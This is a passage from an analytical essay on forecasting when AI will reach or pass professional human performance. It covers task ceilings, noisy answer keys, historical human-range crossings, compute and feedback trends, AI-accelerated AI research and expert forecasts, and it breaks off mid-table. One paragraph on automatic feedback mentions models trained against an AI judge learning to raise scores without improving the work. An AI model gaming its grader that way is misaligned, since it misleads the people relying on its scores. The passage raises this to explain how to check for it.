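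Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that the scenario is on track. He compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the original scenario has AI completing tasks more than 100 times as long as those it completed inside the companies. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's real time horizon was about 12 minutes. He acknowledges objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The scenario's date for a superhuman coder is still more than three months away, and METR's tests and the companies' internal records could still lead to different conclusions about whether the scenario came true.

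## Finding the ceiling and placing human performance against it

*AI 2027* assumed the ceiling of its RE-Bench curve instead of estimating it. A forecaster can often estimate both the ceiling and the human level from evidence outside the curve, such as the rules of the task and the mistakes professionals make.

The task ceiling is the best result possible with the information and time allowed. The technology in use has its own ceiling, which may be much lower, as it was for propeller aircraft. Machines have room to pass professionals who perform well below the task ceiling, but today's methods could stop improving before they do. If professionals already perform at the task ceiling, no method can do more than match them.

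### Limits that no machine can beat

Physics can reveal a technology's ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that a smart engineer could have worked out, without looking at the speed record, that ramjets top out at around 3,500 km/h.

A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a limit for every possible method, including any that future machines use. For example, any method that sorts ten items by comparing two at a time needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain, so 21 comparisons are not enough to leave only one. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of a limit than a record that has stood for 20 years.

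Some games have a known ceiling because researchers have solved them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the end of progress in draughts to 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that either side can force a draw. A draw is therefore the best possible result against a perfect player. World champion Marion Tinsley drew six games in a row with the program Chinook in 1994, before illness ended the match. Chinook was not yet perfect, but the six draws suggest that the best human was already near the ceiling. Results against weaker players could still improve, since the proof doesn't show how best to exploit their mistakes.

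Chess remains unsolved, and AI Impacts said in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that it knew of no upper bound on performance. The best program had a rating of 3,558 in July 2020, compared with a human record of 2,882. The rating formula implies that a player with this 676-point lead would take about 98% of the points in a match, although the two ratings come from different lists. The ceiling must be at least as high as the best program. It is known exactly for positions with seven or fewer pieces, because programmers have worked out the correct result of each one. We could measure how far grandmasters are from perfect play in these positions by having them play from them and counting the wins and draws they let slip.

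When the skill is prediction, chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% chance of returning within a month, and the other half have a 40% chance. If the hospital wanted a yes or no for each patient, even a forecaster who knew each patient's group could do no better than always answering no, which would be right 75% of the time.

Asking for probabilities rewards skill only slightly. A common score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a return as 1 and no return as 0, so lower is better. The perfect forecaster scores 0.165. Someone who knows only the overall rate and says 25% for every patient scores 0.1875. If doctors already score 0.17, machines can improve on them by at most 0.005.

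That limit depends on the information available. A blood test that split the 40% group into patients at 10% and patients at 70% would raise the ceiling for anyone who saw the results. A forecaster can estimate how much is unpredictable by finding pairs of patients with nearly identical records and counting how often only one returned. Sparse records will make the outcomes look more random than they are.

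### When the answer key sets the cap

Many tests grade a machine by whether it agrees with experts. If the experts disagree with one another, no machine can agree with all of them.

Suppose each radiologist correctly classifies 90% of scans as healthy or diseased, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two radiologists agree when both are right (81% of scans) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82%. A forecaster who knows only how often they agree, A, can work backwards to their accuracy, q:

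q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Now let one radiologist's opinions serve as the answer key. A machine with accuracy a matches the key with probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). The majority opinion of three radiologists is right on 97.2% of scans and makes a better key:

| True accuracy of whoever takes the test | Score against one radiologist | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 78% |
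| 90% (another radiologist) | 82% | 88% |
| 95% | 86% | 92% |
| 100% | 90% | 97% |

When one radiologist's readings serve as the answer key, perfect performance scores only eight points above human level. Machines that made no mistakes would level off at 90%, which could easily be mistaken for a 10% error rate.

Rare diseases make the distortion worse. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* collects studies of ophthalmologists who looked for this eye disease in photographs. Judged against the pooled opinion of several experts, they caught 82% of the diseased eyes on average and correctly cleared 95% of the healthy ones. If the pooled experts considered 100 of 1,000 photographs diseased, a typical ophthalmologist would flag 82 of those and 45 healthy ones, or 127 in all. A machine that agreed with the pooled experts on every photograph would flag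 only 82 of those 127, so it would seem to miss 35% of cases when graded against that one ophthalmologist.

Pooling helps less if experts make the same mistakes, and a machine that learns those mistakes can score above the cap without being right more often. The cap is also less strict when a test allows several guesses. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are wrong, yet a 2016 system had an error rate of only 3.3%. This is possible because the test accepts any of five guesses, and a plausible wrong label is often among them. Only 43% of the errors counted against that system were its own, and the rest came from the labels or the scoring rules.

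### Why professionals are rarely at the ceiling

The way people become professionals gives no reason to expect them to perform at the task ceiling. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and reading scans and writing code are too recent for it to have acted on them. Even the abilities it did favour fall short of their best. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that each generation brings new harmful mutations, which selection must then remove.

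Short careers also limit how much professionals can learn. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, 220 days a year, sees 330,000 in 30 years, and a developer with enough data can train a machine on more. The best chess players still had more to learn when programs overtook them. AI Impacts thinks the human rating record of 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014, is probably higher than it would have been without programs to learn from.

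People can also keep only a few things in mind at once, and they make mistakes. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes a small test in which university students attempted 20 competition problems. One who disliked mathematics solved eight. Another, who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), solved 18 and missed two through small arithmetic errors. With more time to check, the medallist would probably have reached the ceiling of 20. The gap can be much larger in professional work. Läubli and colleagues found errors in more than half of the sentences in the human translation they studied.

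The best humans could still be closer to the ceiling than to ordinary practitioners, as *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, suggests for chess. An average player is rated about 1,500 and Carlsen reached 2,882, which is 1,382 points higher. The claim fails only if perfect play would be rated more than 1,382 points above Carlsen, at over 4,264. Even if the claim is true, programs beat the best humans easily.

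One reply in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that pushing machines far beyond the best humans may often be expensive, because the human brain is large compared with current AI systems. If so, cost could stop progress just as effectively as a limit on the task, but that wouldn't show that professionals are at the task ceiling.

Human professionals are probably close to the ceiling in some skills. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and most people make few mistakes when copying clear print or naming common objects in sharp photographs. Native speakers are near the ceiling at judging whether a sentence sounds natural, because their reactions define the right answer. Experts who predict nearly random events may also be near it, because nobody can do much better. For these skills, a forecaster should expect machines to match professionals but not to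 pull far ahead.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the argument that, because all human brains have nearly the same design, machines should pass almost instantly from the level of the weakest humans to that of the best. It notes that breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the working machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve.

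Past cases are a better guide than either argument. The table counts from the earliest date at which machines had reached a known human level:

| Skill | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Roughly level with the world champion, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Above beginner, by 1987 | Best human, 2017 | 30 or more |
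| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20, without reaching the best human |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below experts, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 |
| Limit hold'em poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Competitive programming | Median contestant, 2022 | Above the best human, 2026 | 4 |
| Image recognition | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |
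| Olympiad mathematics | Silver medal, 2024 | Perfect score, 2026 | 2 |

The dates are less certain than they look. The chess program Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player in May 2017, supported by a later version's 89 wins in 100 games against the May version. In poker, the program Polaris beat a team of professionals years before Cepheus became unbeatable, and using that result would shorten the time taken to cross the human range to about ten years. Johnson also puts the crossing for eye disease at around ten years, though the dates given are 20 years apart.

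The conditions of a match matter as much as its date. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a strong professional at StarCraft, a fast strategy video game. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes the objection of many observers that the program won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reports that by October 2019 AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, which still leaves out the very best.

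Estimates of human performance can come from very few people. For image recognition, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner level on five people, the researchers and some friends, who scored from 74% to 89%, and its trained level on one annotator, who had an error rate of 5.1%. Machines took more than 14 years to reach the bottom of that range, then three years to cross it.

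### The fast crossings of 2025 and 2026

Competitive programmers solve algorithmic problems against the clock. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated that DeepMind's system ranked in the top 54.3% on average across ten contests, a little below the median contestant. Progress was even faster against a stronger group, the students at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where machines went from the middle of the field to above the best human in two years. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that its system scored 213 points in 2024, which put it in the 49th percentile. A year later, OpenAI placed in the 98th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*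 (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system also scored well above the human level, with 8,300 points on the algorithmic problems against 4,300 for the best human. It solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithmic division. So the top programmers of 2025 were already well below the task ceiling, though no machine had yet shown this on that kind of problem.

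AI improved just as fast at Olympiad mathematics. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that one leading program for writing formal proofs could prove only one of the 20 IMO problems in a standard test set, an easy one from 1959. Other AI systems reached silver-medal level in 2024 and gold in 2025, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The best of 2025 scored 35 points out of 42. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A perfect score shows that machines have caught up with the best contestants, but the test cannot measure how far ahead they might be.

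IMO contestants are school students, so the result doesn't show where professional mathematicians would rank. *Soohak* (2026) gave 79 research-level problems to five teams of people, including one of researchers with doctorates. Only one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved more of the problems than all the teams combined. The best single team consisted of mathematics students with olympiad experience, not the researchers, so the top human score may not belong to the professionals named in a forecast. The comparison between people and models is rough because the people had a time limit and the models had a limit on the length of their output.

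### How far the table narrows a forecast

The nine crossings took from two to 49 years, with a median of 20. The three shortest all began in 2012 or later, but slow crossings that began recently are still under way and so are missing from the table. For example, a skill in which machines reached the starting level in 2022 can appear in a table from 2026 only if the crossing took four years or less. The three short crossings are therefore weak evidence that a new skill will take about three years.

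Suppose machines reach beginner level at ten skills in the same year. They pass the best humans at three of them after three, five and eight years, and are still behind at the other seven after ten years. A table that lists only the completed crossings would give an average of 5.3 years, even though most of the skills take more than ten.

The speed-up is probably still real. Machines had reached the starting level of the six older skills by 1998, so both fast and slow crossings had plenty of time to happen, yet none took less than 18 years. Starting levels explain part of the difference, since the count of years starts at a median contestant for programming and a silver medallist for mathematics. But they can't explain all of it, because the eye-disease programs also started just below expert level and took 20 years.

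The table also over-represents skills that are easy to score. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games, and the recent additions are contests with exact rules or marking schemes. Developers choose such skills because a program can practise them millions of times and get immediate feedback. The table omits physical dexterity and contract translation. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* judged robots to be below humans at physical dexterity except in specific tasks, and a client may take years to discover a mistranslated clause in a contract.

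If a new skill were a random draw from the same pool as the nine in the table, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being the fastest of the ten and a one-in-ten chance of being the slowest. That leaves an 80% chance that it takes between two and 49 years. Using only the three recent cases narrows the range to between two and four years, but by the same reasoning the chance of landing in it is just 50%. Because the table leaves out unfinished crossings, a skill that falls outside either range is more likely to be slower than faster.

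Time already spent in the human range is also useful evidence. If machines passed beginner level at a skill ten years ago and still trail the best professionals, the three fast cases no longer apply. The other six took another eight to 39 years from that point. That range is probably too long, since those crossings happened when AI research had far fewer people and computers.

The table is better evidence about the ceiling than about dates. If the best humans were usually at the task ceiling, machines would match them and stop improving, as they nearly had to in draughts. In chess, programs were still improving 14 years after they passed the best human. This doesn't prove that machines will reach professional level at a new skill, because the table leaves out skills at which they stalled below that level. But anyone who expects machines to stall just short of professional level needs a reason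 specific to that skill, such as a noisy answer key or outcomes that nobody can predict.

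## Checking whether the causes of improvement will last

Even when professionals perform well below the best possible level at a task, machines will pass them only if the causes of the machines' improvement last long enough. Piston engines, for example, reached their limits long before aircraft did. A forecaster can look for such a limit in advance by working out what produced the gains so far and how much more of it is available.

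| Cause | What to measure | Parity may be close if | Parity may be far off if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Gain in the skill from each tenfold increase | Planned increases would close the gap | The gap needs more chips than the industry can supply |
| Training data | Gain from each doubling of relevant examples | Many good examples remain unused | More examples no longer help, or owners keep them secret |
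| Better methods | Fall in the computing power that a fixed score requires | Several separate methods are adding gains | One method supplies nearly all the gains and is near its limit |
| Money | Revenue compared with the cost of further progress | Customers already pay well for the skill | Progress depends on investors' patience |
| Automatic feedback | Cost, speed and accuracy of checking an attempt | A program can check most of the work | Only experts can check it, or the result takes years to appear |

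### Computing power and money

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Multiplying those two rates gives 5.2, close to the estimated growth in computing power, so higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

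Suppose machines need three more tenfold increases in computing power to match professionals at a skill. That will take 4.3 years if computing power grows fivefold a year, but 7.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

The slower rate is a realistic possibility. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new chips' computing power doubles every year. Starting at 2%, that share would reach 100% in under six years.

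The leading developers can increase their computing capacity faster than the industry for a while by buying a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for another year of roughly fourfold growth in capacity, based on outside forecasts of their power supply. Data centre construction gives some indication of later growth. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

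Developers also have to divide their chips between training and serving customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. But developers can get more out of each chip. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

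A shortage of money could limit the growth of computing before a shortage of chips does. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $2.6 trillion a year, so the growth has to slow unless revenue rises at a similar pace.

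Revenue had kept up by early 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. These are company totals, so a forecaster also needs to know who pays for the skill in question. Revenue from programming tools can fund their improvement, but a skill with a small market may improve only as a by-product of work on general models.

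### Training data and better methods

Training data is harder to count, partly because developers disclose little about what they use. For a single skill, the number of good examples matters more than the total amount of text. A legal translator who works 220 days a year at 2,500 words a day translates 16.5 million words in 30 years. A developer could collect many careers' worth of published legal text, but clients' explanations and the disputes that exposed mistakes are mostly confidential.

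Developers can test whether more examples would help by training the same system on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of their data. If the last doubling added as much as the earlier ones, more data would probably still help. If it added almost nothing, something else is limiting the system. Machines can also generate examples, and *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* observes that researchers keep finding ways around data shortages, though nobody knows how long they can keep doing so.

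Better methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices for a given level of performance are dropping faster than for any earlier transformative technology. But cheaper chips and price competition also contribute to these declines. And because the declines are for abilities that machines already have, they show that developers can afford to push further but don't show whether doing so will work.

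Developers can usually increase the computing power for a new method quickly at first. While reasoning training takes 1% of a developer's computing budget, the developer can increase it tenfold by moving another 9% of the budget to it. Once it takes half, the developer can double it only once more before further growth requires a larger total budget. *METR Time Horizons* based its forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 on this limit. That forecast could still come true, so it is worth finding out what share of computing power goes to each method.

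### Why automatic feedback matters so much

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error:

1. The system attempts a task many times.
2. A checker scores each attempt. For code it can run tests, and for mathematics it can compare the answer or verify the proof.
3. Training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely.
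4. Developers repeat this with harder tasks as the system improves.

The cost of checking limits how far this can go. If training takes ten million attempts, checking them all would cost $10,000 with a software test that costs a tenth of a cent to run, but $2 billion with a legal translator who charges $200 to review each contract. The time needed for checking also matters. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of work whose success is slow to confirm.

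A cheap checker that makes mistakes can do more harm than good, especially on hard tasks. Suppose it passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the system being trained is right half the time, about 1% of the answers that pass are wrong, but if it is right only 1% of the time, about half are wrong, and training rewards errors almost as often as correct solutions.

Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to learn from, so it is better at improving a weak skill than at creating one from nothing. A system that solves a task once in 50 attempts can learn from that solution, while one that would need a million attempts may never produce a solution.

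Many skills are only partly checkable by a program. A program can confirm that the dates, sums and defined terms in a translated contract match the original, but not that a clause has the same legal effect. Developers can use another AI model to judge the rest, but a system trained against that judge may learn to earn higher scores without translating better. Forecasters can check for this by seeing whether legal translators still agree with the judge after the training. Parity could come soon if they do and their own ratings of the translations are rising. A rise in the judge's scores alone is not evidence that parity is near.

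### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

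The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They then ran six-month-ahead hindcasts, adding one observation to the data each time.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

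The three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and developers have worked hardest. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning has not focused on. This suggests that progress on even a checkable skill can fail to accelerate if the working conditions differ from those in training. The evidence is thin because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

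Feedback may not be the whole explanation either. Within a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power while they answered, and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes. It also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check, so a forecaster has no grounds for applying the two-to-threefold figure to contract translation.

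A forecaster can learn little about ceilings from the study, since none of its eight curves levels off. The researchers also separated reasoning models from the rest after seeing what those models could do, which no forecaster could have done in early 2024. Still, the faster trend has continued since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 150.

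### Skills that machines cannot do yet

If a system scores zero three years in a row, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation suits tasks that systems already do passably but fails for those they cannot do at all. One example is a table of AI's abilities that Andrew Ng published in 2016. It left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which seemed central by 2025. A forecaster who extended the trends of 2016 would have predicted only improvements in the abilities the table listed.

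Erdil proposes reasoning from what a task requires. The human brain proves that certain resources are enough for anything people can do by thinking:

- about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second to run
- about 10²⁴ operations to train, since a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30
- as much training data as a person takes in during that time
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, the size limit set by the human genome, which evolution found with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations

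For most tasks, developers by 2025 had everything on this list except the algorithm. Erdil estimated that they had used between 10³⁰ and 10²⁶ operations on AI and would increase that total about 1,000-fold by 2030. If the search is equally likely to succeed at each power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the increase covers three of the 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the reasoning, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argued that the true chance was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

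The 20% estimate depends heavily on guesses about the search. Starting from 10²⁶ operations lowers it to 16%. If engineers search less blindly than evolution and need at most 10³⁵ operations, it rises to 60%.

The list also can't be used to rank skills, because the same brain performs all of them. To rank them, Erdil adds that people should be matched first at skills where machines have the biggest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. Evolution has refined sight and movement for far longer than scientific reasoning, so machines should match people at science earlier than many economists expected.

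The order of events since March 2025 fits this explanation well. Machines passed the best contestants at programming and drew level with them at olympiad mathematics, while physical dexterity lagged. But automatic feedback would explain the same order, because code and mathematics are also the easiest skills to check. The two explanations differ on abstract work that is hard to check, and Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests found models weaker there. That favours feedback as the explanation, though the evidence covers only a few tasks.

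Nobody has scored forecasts based on requirements as strictly as Farmer and Lafond scored forecasts based on trends. Erdil's essay collects failed extrapolations, but its best-known forecast based on requirements is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which can't be scored yet.

The approach is more useful as a checklist for one skill than for predicting dates. For example, developers have the legal reference works and texts in both languages needed for contract translation, but they mostly lack the necessary information about what the client meant and which past translations led to disputes. Rising scores on a benchmark that used only published texts would not reveal this gap.

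### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, so better methods could start arriving faster. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

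The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

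METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, which makes its judgment more credible than a company's own claim, but the 80% figure is still an informed guess.

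METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic's public figures also suggest this. Its *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

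If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from training computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double.
2. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, and experiments don't increase, labour has to grow by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
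3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure would have to be around ten.

Some Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold speed-up in informal polls, but METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had not thought much about their answers. A skeptic could also reverse Cotra's argument and conclude that AI has not doubled progress, because a tenfold speed-up of researchers is hard to believe.

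The acceleration has other possible explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reasoning training a year later. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with this explanation, because a trend that includes OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025.

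Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, draws attention to the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He assumes that progress in software is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if computing power for research stayed the same, but only twice as much if that computing power also doubled. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips, and Tadepalli estimates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't show how much additional computing power researchers used for experiments.

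The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated recent trends in several ways and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched that speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

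Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so they are less independent than they look. If AI's share is 50%, its contribution falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The model's dates also move later when it has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

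A speed-up today doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each unit of improvement lets AI research produce another 0.8 units. The gains then shrink each round and add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five units. If each unit instead produces another 1.2, the gains grow until something stops them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the recent doubling as evidence against the view that extra labour helps little without more computing power for experiments, but he still thinks a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration later.

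Forecasters can easily count AI's help with research twice when predicting progress on one skill. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months already reflects the help AI gives researchers now, so only further acceleration should change the forecast date. Faster research also helps least with skills that have slow feedback, because it can't make a contract dispute reach court sooner.

### When nobody knows the cause

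Some causes remain unknown after these checks. For example, no one can measure whether researchers will find another method as productive as reasoning training. Forecasters can start with Lindy's law, the default assumption that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A trend that has run for seven years will end within two only if more than seven ninths of its life has passed, and the chance of that is two ninths, the 22% given earlier for the rise of AI. In general, a trend that has run for T years has a chance of T/(T + x) of lasting at least x more. For a seven-year trend:

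| Further years | Chance of lasting at least that long |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 63 | 10% |

It is questionable to assume that a forecaster observes a trend at a random moment, because people tend to ask about trends when something remarkable is happening. If a trend lasts ten years, a forecaster who predicts every day that it will last at least as long again is right for the first five years and wrong for the last five. The rule is therefore right half the time, but the forecaster can't use it to tell when the second half has begun. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the rule with geysers but doesn't provide data on how long past trends lasted.

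Any knowledge of the cause should override the rule. A candle that has burned for three hours and has a centimetre left will not burn for another three. The rule assumes ignorance, so it is poorly suited to AI progress as a whole, because people know a good deal about the chips, money and feedback behind it. A trend can also end by speeding up, as the growth in time horizons did in 2024.

The start date, which changes the answer so much for AI as a whole, is easier to choose for a single cause with a clear beginning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so gains from reasoning training have lasted about two and a quarter years. Under the rule, they have a 31% chance of ending within another year. A forecaster could start with that figure and raise it after learning that reasoning training already takes half of developers' computing budgets.

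## Weighing expert and crowd forecasts

Lindy's law uses only the age of a trend. A forecaster can also ask for the opinions of people who follow AI closely, because they know far more, including which training methods are new and what developers plan to build. Their opinions improve on a curve only if they draw on information the curve leaves out.

### When an expert repeats the curve

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of the year. The best score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast simply extended the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174.

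Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was also mostly an extrapolation of the trend. Cotra explained in March that the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours, so the forecast was about a quarter of a doubling above the trend. Extending METR's trend line and then treating Cotra's forecast as independent evidence counts most of the evidence twice.

The March revision to more than 100 hours was based on more evidence. Besides the new reading for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra cited AI agents that had written a C compiler and adapted a large game to run on a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. METR's chart included no such projects. But they were unusually well specified, and the January forecast has so far proved closer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026,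 but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

Opinion is most useful where no trend exists yet. Cotra thought AI would probably solve the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, though no model had solved the hardest one in 2025. That forecast was right, as RedNote got a perfect score in July. Cotra also thought AI probably still couldn't write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, but by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

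### Forecasts made years ahead

The best test with forecasts scored over several years is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

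By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
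| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
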